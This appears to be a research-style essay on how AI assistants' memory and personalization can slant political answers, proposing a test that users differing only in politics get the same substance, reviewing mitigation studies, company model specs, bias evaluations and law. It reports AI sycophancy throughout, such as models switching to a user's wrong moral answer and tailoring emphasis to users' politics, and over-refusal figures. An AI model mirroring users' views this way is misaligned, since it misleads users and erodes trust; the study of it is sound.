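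A harder objection is that no neutral point exists, so nobody can measure progress toward it. However, developers can run some useful tests without one. They can check whether Ana and Ben get the same evidence, whether supporters of each position recognize their own case in the answer, and whether both sides approve of it about equally, as Stray and colleagues did. Each test can miss something. For example, giving everyone the same left-leaning answer passes the first test but could fail the other two.

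Balance can also go too far. When Fisher and colleagues tested several older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. A developer has to decide which questions are open before it can balance its answers. That decision can't be neutral, but the developer can make it publicly and apply it to Ana and Ben alike.

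## Adapting style but not substance

An assistant could treat Ana and Ben alike by telling both the same things about a wealth tax while adapting its style to each of them. This design would keep much of the convenience of personalization, and developers can test whether a product follows it.

### A requirement that developers can test

Take two user profiles, u and u′, that differ only in the user's politics. When both users ask the same question, the answers should contain the same claims, arguments and sources, with the same weight, apart from the variation that occurs even when one user asks twice. As a formula:

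excess = D(A_u, A_u′) − D(A_u, A*_u)

Here A_u and A_u′ are the answers to users u and u′, A*_u is a second answer to user u, and D measures how much two answers differ in substance. The assistant meets the requirement if the excess, averaged over many questions and repeats, is close to zero.

The requirement applies only when the user's profile changes and the question stays the same, so it doesn't cover differences that come from how users word their questions. If Ana asks for a one-sided flyer, the assistant can write one, because a conservative who made the same request would get the same flyer.

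Suppose an assistant gives these answers about raising taxes on the wealthy:

- **Ana:** "A rise would bring in revenue, according to the Treasury, and reduce inequality. Some economists expect lower investment."
- **Ben:** "A rise would bring in revenue, according to the Treasury. But economists expect lower investment, and owners may move money abroad."
- **Ana, asking again:** "A rise would bring in revenue, according to the Treasury, and reduce inequality. Some economists expect lower investment, and owners may move money abroad."

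Each component below gets a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Component | How to score it | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ana again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and arguments | Share that appears in only one of the two answers | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sources | The same, for named sources | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | Difference in the share of arguments that favor the tax | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Conclusion | 0 if the same, 1 if opposite | 0 | 0 |
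| Average | | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The excess is about 0.1, so half of the gap between Ana's and Ben's answers is ordinary variation. But a low average can hide a serious failure. If two answers matched except that one ended in "yes" and the other in "no", their average distance would be only 0.25, so developers should also set a limit for each component. The scores also don't reflect the word "some", which makes the economists in Ana's answers sound like a minority.

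Measuring the distance between answers is a poor way to detect small, steady shifts. Suppose the slant of repeated answers to each user follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation (SD), and Ana's answers average 0.2 SD to the left of Ben's. That shift would add only about 0.01 SD to the average distance between their answers. Auditors should also report the average difference in slant, because random variation cancels out in that average. An assistant should pass only if the whole confidence interval falls below a limit the developer set in advance.

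Hagar's design is suitable for studying how people's assistants find political information. It changes only what the assistant remembers about the user and keeps the question and the available search results the same, which isolates memory's effect on how the model uses those results. A full test of a product should also let the assistant choose its own searches, because memory can affect those too.

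Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have already run a simpler test in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They reversed the preferences stored in user profiles, and 94.8% of the answers flipped to the opposite side. They seem to have started with questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, so this is not the failure rate for questions in general.

Some developers would reject the requirement itself. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) rules out personalization for factual questions and mechanical tasks such as translation, but accepts differences in emphasis on open-ended questions, such as whether an account of a historical event focuses on cultural impact or military strategy. Choosing the emphasis this way is reasonable for a history enthusiast, but doing so on Ana's tax question would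 permit the kind of slant that the Princeton audit found.

### Withholding political information

The simplest way to meet the requirement is to keep the user's politics out of the model's input when a question is contested, but it is hard to decide what to remove. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, ChatGPT's answers followed views that users' remarks only implied, so removing labels such as "conservative" isn't enough. But removing everything that correlates with politics would leave memory with little use.

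*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with PersistBench, a set of tests for the misuse of memory. A strict filter that passed on only memories close in meaning to the question cut leakage, the rate at which unrelated memories affected answers, from 56.2% to 24.4%. But models then failed to use a helpful memory in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%. Sorting memories under headings such as health and finance, without removing any, reduced leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average and didn't make models miss helpful ones more often. But sycophancy barely changed, staying at about 95%.

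Even accurate and relevant memories can mislead a model. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3% in a test using only such memories. Every answer that changed from right to wrong had followed the memory. A filter that removes only false or irrelevant memories would therefore not prevent these errors.

The way a system writes its notes also matters. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated chats in which a user defended a mistaken view, including views on moral dilemmas with a widely agreed answer. With the full chat as context, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of the moral dilemmas. With notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system, it did so in about 41%. The notes recorded the user's claims but tended to leave out the assistant's objections. The researchers tried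 three remedies:

| Version of memory | Switched to the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on a separate test of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's ordinary notes | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Notes with a warning that they may contain opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| A prose summary of both sides of the chat | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries reduced sycophancy the most and didn't harm recall, but sycophancy was still about twice as high as with the full chat. Bensal and colleagues expect summaries to work less well over time, as old and new claims begin to conflict. For Ana, the results suggest that the note "supports a wealth tax" is riskier than "supports a wealth tax; we also discussed evidence that investment could fall".

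### Drafting the substance first

An assistant can also write the substance without the profile and use the profile only to adapt the wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. Find phrases in the question that reveal who the user is, and check whether removing each one would change the information needed.
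2. Remove the irrelevant phrases and write a neutral answer.
3. Adapt the presentation of that answer to the user.
4. Check that the adapted answer still means the same. If it doesn't, show the neutral one.

They tested the first two steps with 18 identities, such as being Muslim, being unemployed or having a PhD, and measured how much the quality of answers varied between them. The variation was 77% lower on average than with ordinary prompting, and accuracy didn't fall. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity was less reliable, and on harmful requests it increased the variation by 32%.

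With the final check, the answers still differed in reading level, and the differences in quality stayed small. When the researchers asked a model to adapt its style for readers with a high school education or a PhD but skipped the check, the answers differed more in reading level, but in two of three tests they also differed more in quality.

This is promising but indirect evidence about politics. Most of the original differences were small. On one factual test, the method reduced Llama 3.3's average variation from 0.89 to 0.15 percentage points. Users stated their identities outright, none of the identities was political, and a score for correct answers doesn't measure changes of emphasis. The logic still applies to politics, because Ana's stored politics can't affect a draft that the model writes without seeing them. Each answer takes several extra steps, which would make the assistant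 slower and more expensive to run.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Developers can instead train a model to ignore the user's politics. In consistency training, the model first answers a neutral question. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion, and trains the model to give the same answer anyway. With a user profile as the cue, the training would minimize

loss = −log p(A₀ | q, u)

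where A₀ is the model's answer to question q without a profile, and p(A₀ | q, u) is the probability that it gives this answer when it sees profile u. The loss falls as the neutral answer becomes more likely despite the profile. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that this method reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash, as did a version that matches the model's internal activity instead of its text.

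Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method and found two drawbacks. The models became less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost about as much influence. This matters less for contested questions, where a user's opinion is not a correct or incorrect hint, but a model trained this way might also ignore a detail it needs, such as the user's job. The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. Two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the influence of hints at the end of the prompt. So a model that has learned to ignore a profile at the top of its input might still follow an opinion that Ana adds after her question.

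The formula above also trains the model to copy everything in the neutral answer, A₀, so the model loses its ability to adapt its style. If A₀ leans left, the model learns to lean left for everyone. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen problems a model already has.

A better method would reward a model for matching substance only, and Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, provide a useful template. They paired topics rather than users, such as socialism with capitalism, and rewarded a model for treating both in the same way. Because a model can look balanced by hedging on everything, they multiplied two scores:

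reward = balance × helpfulness

An evasive answer then gets little or no reward, even if it is balanced. The full training also included prompts that rewarded only helpfulness. It raised the small model Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% on consistency of framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. The trained model outscored every frontier model in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 (38.0% and 76.3%). Training on pairs of users would need the same safeguard, because an assistant that was equally evasive with Ana and Ben would fully meet the invariance requirement.

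### Checking an answer before showing it

According to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain and colleagues recommend building models that detect when they are mirroring a user and flag excessive agreement. Ning and colleagues' system, MemAdapter, goes further. It determines what each memory may influence, keeps a hidden record of what supports each part of the answer, and checks that record before showing the answer. In their example, a cardiologist's profession is a good reason to use technical terms, but not to recommend the treatment she prefers when the evidence on a patient favors another.

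On PersistBench, MemAdapter reduced failures due to sycophancy from about 80% to between 51% and 59%, depending on the memory system. A simple instruction against sycophancy lowered them by at most 11.5 percentage points. But MemAdapter can suppress useful personalization. With GPT-5.6-sol, accuracy on tasks that call for personal memories fell by 4 to 9 points with three of the five memory systems and rose slightly with the other two.

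Self-checking works best on problems that are easy to see. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether they needed the personal information before answering. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were typical:

| Measure (higher is better) | No personal information | Personal information | Personal information and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal references | 100 | 51.7 | 96.5 |
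| Resisting sycophancy | 99.8 | 24.1 | 56.0 |
| Including options useful to that user | 84.1 | 36.6 | 42.1 |

The self-check removed nearly all the irrelevant references but restored few of the missing options. An assistant could likewise stop mentioning Ana's union and still leave out arguments because of it.

### Where wording carries a position

These methods work only if a person or a model can tell style from substance, and ordinary language often mixes them. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax, but "death tax" makes it sound like a penalty for dying. A check on literal meaning would accept either term. *ENTRUST* (2021) made partisan arguments sound more trustworthy by using one model to change a sentence's connotations and another to check that its literal meaning stayed the same.

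Such differences can affect what people think. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which the same choice was described in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The wording shifted moral judgments by an average of 0.50 SD, though the effect is smaller after correcting for publication bias. Opinions about a familiar tax are probably harder to shift than judgments about an unfamiliar dilemma. An assistant can reduce this effect by using a tax's legal name with everyone. If Ben writes "death tax", it can refer to "the estate tax, which opponents call the death tax".

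Phan and colleagues point out that the order of arguments also matters. "The tax raised money, but some firms left" gives a worse impression of the tax than "Some firms left, but the tax raised money", because "but" emphasizes what follows it. A checklist of arguments would give both sentences the same score. Jain and colleagues similarly note that a model can adopt a user's ideological perspective without explicitly endorsing it.

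Examples suggest whose interests count, whether the example is a school that a tax keeps open or a workshop that it closes. The assistant can give every user both examples, or use one that favors neither side, such as how the tax office would value a painting.

Shortening an answer forces the assistant to choose what to leave out. Suppose a full answer has four arguments on each side and Ana prefers short replies. If the assistant ranks the arguments before it sees her profile and keeps the top two from each side, the answer is less detailed but still balanced. If it keeps the four that seem most relevant to her, shortening the answer can let her politics affect its substance.

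A warm tone can sound like agreement. "That's a fair point" endorses what Ana said, whereas "I can see why this matters to you" only acknowledges her concern, and the assistant could say it to Ben as well. Kelley and Riedl found that personalization made replies to moral disputes gentler without changing the verdict, but in debates it also made replies more open to the user's position. Readers may not be able to tell whether only the tone has changed or the substance has too.

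Automated checks can miss all of these problems, so developers should also ask people. They could show readers from both parties an answer written for Ana and one written for Ben, without saying who received which, and ask which side each answer favors. If readers usually say that Ana's answer favors the left and Ben's favors the right, the wording still reflects the users' politics, even if the arguments match.

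### Recasting an argument in the reader's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, present it as a way to communicate across political divides. Stanford News (2015) reports that in their experiments, appeals to fairness and equality persuaded conservatives to support same-sex marriage less effectively than appeals to values that conservatives hold more strongly. The researchers found similar results when they argued for national health insurance to conservatives and for high military spending to liberals.

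Later evidence is mixed. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024), an experiment with 715 US adults, found no benefit from matching messages to people's moral values. However, participants rated messages as less effective when the values in them didn't match their own.

The case for a wealth tax could take either of these forms:

- "A wealth tax is fair, because children shouldn't start life so far apart."
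- "A wealth tax is a patriotic duty, because people who prospered here owe something to the country."

The fairness and patriotic arguments give different reasons, and someone could accept one and reject the other. Moral reframing therefore changes the substance of an answer, and an assistant that gave Ana only the fairness argument and Ben only the patriotic one would fail the invariance requirement. Reframing is also persuasion if the assistant uses Ben's values to move him toward a conclusion it has already settled on. Unlike view-matched answers, this could bring Ana's and Ben's views closer together, but the assistant would still be choosing the conclusion.

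Reframing is less troubling when Ana asks for help with a letter to Ben, because she has chosen the goal and he knows the letter is from her. An assistant can also give everyone several moral arguments for each side. Ana would read that a wealth tax may be unfair to people who already paid tax on their savings, and Ben would read that it may be a patriotic duty. Both would get the same substance, including an opposing argument that appeals to their own values.

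### When users need different facts

Suppose a bill raises the tax on inheritances, exempts some farmland, and changes overtime rules in hospitals. A farmer and a nurse who ask how it affects them need different facts. Giving both the same answer would be less useful, but an assistant that picks whatever seems relevant to each user could easily end up selecting facts that fit the user's politics.

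A possible rule is that a personal detail may change which facts an answer includes if the user would need those facts whatever their politics. The assistant should then include both gains and losses, say which detail it used, and leave the general case for and against the bill unchanged. If r is the practical detail, p and p′ are two political views, and S is the substance of the answer to question q, the rule requires that

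S(q, r, p) = S(q, r, p′)

apart from random variation. A left-wing farmer and a right-wing farmer should get the same facts, although a nurse may get different ones. *ConMem* (2026) applies a similar standard to memory in general. It compares answers written with and without a memory, and counts a change as useful only if it is relevant, fits what the user said before and doesn't stretch the memory too far.

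The rule gives these results in some harder cases:

| What the assistant knows | Question | What the detail may change |
|---|---|---|
| The user farms | "How would the bill affect me?" | Adds the farmland exemption, its limits and the paperwork |
| The user farms | "Is the bill good for the country?" | Nothing in the general case; the assistant may add a separate note about farms |
| The user owns a rifle | "What would this gun bill do?" | Adds whether the rifle needs registering and the penalty for not doing so |
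| The user's child has asthma | "Should the city restrict cars?" | Adds evidence on asthma, and how the limits would affect trips to the doctor |
| The user attends a party's rallies | Any contested question | Nothing |

The rule is hardest to apply in the asthma case, because the relevant facts may mostly favor one side. The answer can then lean that way, since a parent from either party would want to know how traffic affects the child. But the assistant has to look just as hard for facts that favor the other side, such as longer journeys to a clinic.

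A developer could abuse the rule by treating a political opinion as a practical need, for example by arguing that investment is especially relevant to Ben because he writes letters against business taxes. One test is to consider a user in the same job who supports the tax. If the assistant wouldn't give that user the extra material on investment, it is responding to Ben's opinion.

Auditors also have to compare similar users. If 6% of one party's voters farm and 2% of the other's do (invented figures), an assistant that gave facts about farmland only to farmers would give them to the first party's voters three times as often, even if it didn't use anyone's politics. Auditors can remove that difference by comparing farmers who vote for one party with farmers who vote for the other.

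Deciding what is relevant will still produce errors. The relevance check that Zhang and colleagues used matched human judgment on 98.8% of the 500 rewritten questions they inspected. But when a user asked whether Americans were working longer hours, it wrongly kept the detail that the user worked full time, apparently because the topics were related. Such errors may be more common in politics, where a user's opinions are nearly always related to the topic. When the assistant is unsure, it can give everyone the same conditional sentence, such as "If you own farmland, check the exemption." This makes the answer slightly longer, but the assistant doesn't have to guess who is asking.

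## Other designs and the rules developers have adopted

An assistant can handle contested questions by adapting the style but not the substance of its answers. Developers could instead have it match each user's views fully, ignore everything it knows about the user, or let each user decide. The rules that OpenAI and its competitors have published combine parts of several designs.

### Six designs compared

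The ratings below are judgments, not measurements.

| Design | Accuracy | User control | Likely effect on polarization | Privacy | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching | Poor, because awkward facts tend to disappear | Low unless the user asked for it | Preserves divisions, and may widen them for heavy users | Poor; needs the user's politics | Hard |
| One uniform answer | Depends on the answer; an error reaches everyone | Low | May narrow divisions, but any slant pulls everyone the same way | Best; needs no profile | Easy |
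| Declining to answer | No false claims, but no information either | Low | Probably little, depending on where users go next | Good | Easy |
| Balanced default, viewpoint on request | Good if one-sided answers are labeled | High | Slightly moderating for people who keep the default | Good; needs only the request | Moderate |
| Deliberate exposure to opposing arguments | Good if the arguments are sound | Low if imposed, high if chosen | Moderating in short experiments, with some risk of backfire | Poor if the system has to infer the user's side | Moderate |
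| Disclosure with an off switch | Unchanged while personalization is on | High for people who use the switch | Small if few people use it | Better when off | Moderate; gives auditors a baseline |

Full matching is the hardest design to justify on contested questions. When Rathje and colleagues told chatbots to agree with people, those people's attitudes became slightly more extreme. Full matching is also the hardest design to check. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions four times each. If every user gets the same answer, that takes 400 requests. If answers can depend on ten yes-or-no facts about the user, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible profiles, and testing all of them would take 409,600 requests. An auditor can test a sample of profiles but may miss the combination that causes problems.

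Giving every user the same answer avoids that problem, but any slant in the answer then reaches everyone. Nearly all the models the Campinas team tested fell left of the midpoint when they knew nothing about the user, so Ana and Ben would have received answers with the same left lean. Uniform answers also can't adapt in useful ways, so a farmer would have to mention his farm every time he asked how a bill affected him.

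An assistant can decline to answer by refusing to discuss a wealth tax at all, or by discussing the tax without saying whether it is a good idea. Most balanced answers are of the second kind. Refusing the whole subject avoids errors but sends Ana elsewhere, perhaps to a more slanted source. Google chose this kind of refusal in 2024, when it restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer. Auditors can easily count refusals, but they also have to compare them across sides, because an assistant that argues against the tax but refuses to argue for it is biased.

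The survey by Stray and colleagues suggests that developers lose little popularity by making balanced answers the default. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a request for a viewpoint. "Give me a libertarian's answer" is a request, but "I'm a libertarian" only states a fact about the user. How long a request lasts also matters. If Ben tells an assistant to answer as a libertarian from now on, he gets full matching, though with his consent. A developer could limit such requests to the current chat, or label each answer as one perspective so that Ben doesn't forget he asked for it.

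An assistant could also push against its users' views by giving the other side more space than a balanced answer would. The evidence that this changes minds is stronger than the evidence that agreement does, since challenging chatbots had an effect both in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*. But Rathje's participants saw the challenging chatbots as biased, and when Bail and colleagues exposed Twitter users to opposing messages, some moved further from the opposing side. The design also needs the same information as full matching, because an assistant can't argue against Ana's view without knowing it. These objections mostly don't apply if she asks to be challenged.

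Disclosure with an off switch leaves the choice to users, but they can't judge what the switch does by trying it. Suppose Ana's repeated answers to one question vary in slant by one standard deviation (SD), and memory shifts them by 0.10 SD, the average shift in the Princeton audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, she would need

2 × (2.8 / 0.10)² ≈ 1,570

answers with memory on and as many with it off. Even if her answers varied only half as much, she would need about 390 of each. So a switch is more useful to auditors, who can collect that many answers, than to the person who owns the account. Turning memory off also has no effect on the slant of her own questions.

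### How OpenAI ranks its rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of the company's public rules for its models, calls for balanced answers by default and particular viewpoints on request. It gives each rule one of five levels of authority.

| Level | What can override a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | A message from OpenAI |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the company that built the app |
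| User | An explicit instruction from the user or the developer |
| Guideline | All of the above, and indirect cues such as the context or the user's history |

Objectivity is a user-level rule. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. One of OpenAI's examples, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", is almost identical to Ana's question. The approved answer covers revenue for public services and the argument from fairness, then the possible harm to investment and growth, without taking a side.

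Another principle deals with personalization directly. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". Ana's case then follows in steps:

1. Objectivity is above the guideline level, so only an explicit instruction can override it.
2. A memory that she writes flyers for a union is not an instruction.
3. ChatGPT may use that memory to adapt its tone or format, but not to give her a more favorable account of the tax.
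4. If she asks for the union's case, ChatGPT should write it.

This comes close to requiring the style-only design. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants an explicit request because defaults like objectivity are meant to make the model trustworthy and predictable, so they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If Ana has to ask for a slanted answer, she at least knows she is getting one.

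The 2025 rules also cover changes of emphasis, which the Princeton audit identified as the most likely source of ChatGPT's slant. OpenAI forbids steering users, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It also rejects silence as a neutral option because it considers refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda".

However, the rules still allow slanted answers. They require the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence, but don't specify whose acceptance counts. Most people in Ana's union may support a wealth tax, while most people in Ben's business association may oppose it. If the model judged acceptance by the user's own community, it could slant its answers toward the tax for Ana and against it for Ben, and still appear to follow the rules.

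The limit on personalization is also just a recommendation for companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. In one approved example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Users therefore can't assume that the rules for ChatGPT protect them in another company's app.

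### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, the eighth since 2024. It groups the rules under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

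That aim could have weakened the limit on tailoring, because a model that looks for what Ana really wants might conclude that she wants agreement. But the new version keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from guesses about what they want to hear. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the levels of authority essentially unchanged and no change to the red-line principles, which include the limit on personalization.

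OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences. This separates style from substance more sharply than before, at least in the written rules.

The new guidance on context is more relevant to memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes its central rule: "It should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model has to weigh the benefit of using a detail against risks such as the detail being out of date or misunderstood. The table uses Ana to illustrate several of the principles that Cornelißen describes. These examples are not OpenAI's.

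| Guidance | What it could mean for Ana |
|---|---|
| Don't use context just because it is there | Her union work has no place in an answer about whether taxes should rise |
| Don't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference | Writing a one-sided flyer in May doesn't make her answers one-sided in June |
| Separate what the user said from what the model inferred | "Supports a wealth tax" is a stated view only if she stated it |
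| Ask, or state the assumption, when something is unclear or sensitive | "Do you want the case for the tax, or both sides?" |
| Answer fully and accurately when asked how context was used | If her union work affected the examples, the assistant tells her |

Preferences the model infers from context also can't override explicit instructions of the same or higher authority. So if Ana asks for both sides, the model should give her both, even after a long record of one-sided requests.

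Earlier requests can also conflict with later ones. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes OpenAI's example of a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake. Ordering the cake without comment ignores his earlier request, while flatly refusing gives that request too much weight. In the approved response, the model asks whether he is making a deliberate exception. If Ana had asked an assistant always to include objections to her views and then wanted only the case for a tax, it could ask her the same question.

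Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. Using remembered information about a user's politics is one such case. A draft email that reveals a colleague's pregnancy is clearly a mistake, but an answer that gives the revenue argument one extra sentence is much harder to classify.

He also summarizes the guidance as telling the model to work context into its answers silently or naturally where possible. This makes sense for a nut allergy, since few people want a reminder of it with every recipe. On political questions, silent use prevents users from noticing a slant. The requirement to explain how the model used context helps only if Ana thinks to ask and the explanation is correct. A model may be unable to identify what influenced its wording, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's list of sources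 can be incomplete.

OpenAI also points out that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which includes memory. A rule about how the model uses notes doesn't determine which notes the product saves or how it words them. Experiments by Bensal and colleagues showed that the wording of notes can greatly affect sycophancy.

### Whether ChatGPT follows the rules

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what the models do.

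The Princeton audit began two days after the new version came out and found that memory moved ChatGPT's political answers slightly toward the user's party. Taken literally, the objectivity rule forbids even a small shift if the user didn't ask for it. But OpenAI had probably not yet trained its models on the new guidance, so the audit is weak evidence of how well the guidance works. A repeat in 2027 would be a better test.

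On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also updated the version of GPT-6 that ChatGPT offers on its free and low-cost Go plans. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes the company's note that the update reduces overly flattering language. That should make answers less ingratiating but may not change which arguments they contain. In the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts affected people's attitudes more than praise did.

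### What other developers have published

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also makes balance the default. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with conflicting beliefs. Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions, and generally keep its opinions on them to itself. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position in words its supporters would accept, and it should state the facts plainly where the evidence is clear.

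Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily test a rule such as OpenAI's limit on personalization, because they can look for cases that break it. A model with good judgment might handle cases that no rule covers, but it is harder to say in advance what would count as a failure. Anthropic has also built a limit into the product itself by having Claude's memory save political topics only if the user opts in. This protects users even when the model's judgment fails, although Claude could still infer their political views from other saved notes.

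Google's published approach to the Gemini app likewise favors presenting several viewpoints on contested topics by default and lets users ask for just one. Meta's commitments are narrower. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue, and reported that they refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. This goal for the models doesn't govern how an assistant may use memory. Meta later said it would not use people's conversations with its assistant about their political views to target ads, but that doesn't limit how those views affect the assistant's answers.

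xAI, the developer of Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. This lets outsiders read the actual instructions and not just a description of the intended behavior. It also shows how quickly they can change. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, then removed it within days after Grok produced antisemitic posts. But a published system prompt doesn't reveal what a model learned in training, or what memory adds for a particular user. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to Constantin.

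### What the companies' tests measure

OpenAI's main test of political bias, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, with five wordings for each, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. One charged liberal version asks why the country is "funding racist border militarization", and a charged conservative prompt complains that "our country is being invaded". A model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

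- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- escalating the user's slant with similarly charged language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI's test measures whether ChatGPT stays objective when a question is slanted. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no sign of bias) to 1. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. OpenAI found that neutral questions caused little bias and that charged ones caused more, especially when they leaned left.

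The third kind of bias, escalation, is the closest to a view-matched answer. But the test conveys the user's politics only through the wording of the question, so in the notation used earlier it varies w_<t and leaves out U. An assistant could pass it and still give Ana and Ben different answers to the same neutral question. OpenAI also wrote the questions, defined bias and supplied the grader, so independent tests are valuable even if OpenAI did all of this carefully.

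Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, varies the task instead. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, the first request is to argue that the Democrats' health policy is better, and the second is to argue that the Republicans' is. A model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic chose the questions and used Claude as the main grader. Newer models have since replaced all five of these models.

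The paired test is well suited to a design that gives balanced answers by default and viewpoints on request, because it checks that both sides get equally good help when they ask for it. But it doesn't measure how the assistant answers users who haven't asked for a viewpoint. An assistant that wrote excellent essays for both parties could still infer Ben's party from his chats and adjust an answer about tariffs to suit it without telling him.

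So neither test varies the user's stored profile. OpenAI has a broader test of whether its models follow the Spec, with requests and grading instructions for each part. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says that models helped write both and that at least one researcher reviewed each request. Even if this test included profiles, grading answers one at a time would be a poor way to find a small shift between users. For example, an answer might pass if its slant is within 0.5 points of neutral. If memory moved Ana's average to 0.1 points left of neutral and Ben's to 0.1 points right, nearly all their answers could still pass.

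Adding profiles to the existing test would be cheap. A developer could run OpenAI's 500 questions with a left-leaning profile, a right-leaning profile and no profile, twice each, which takes

500 × 3 × 2 = 3,000

answers. The neutral versions of the questions would show the effect of the profile alone, and the charged versions would show whether memory and wording reinforce each other. The profiles should come from the product's real memory system, since a one-line label such as "conservative" is a much plainer cue than most people's saved notes.

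### What the law requires

A US executive order of July 2025 barred "woke" AI from federal contracts, as *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes. The order directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025. These rules cover assistants that federal agencies buy, but not Ana's personal account. They may still affect her indirectly if a company sells the same model to the government and to the public.

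Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An official who asks for one party's case has clearly prompted it, but it is less clear whether an old chat in the assistant's memory counts as a prompt. The order mainly addresses a slant that every user receives, so it doesn't apply well to answers that lean left for one official and right for another.

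Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold for designation is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. It already covers feeds such as Facebook's and TikTok's. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but exceeding the threshold doesn't bring an assistant under the duty until the Commission designates it.

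Even for a designated assistant, the law would cover some parts of an answer more clearly than others. It defines a recommender system as one that suggests information or decides its order and prominence. That definition fits the choice of search links fairly well, but it doesn't clearly cover text the model writes itself. Ana could therefore gain the right to links chosen without her profile and still get a summary of those links that is based on her profile.
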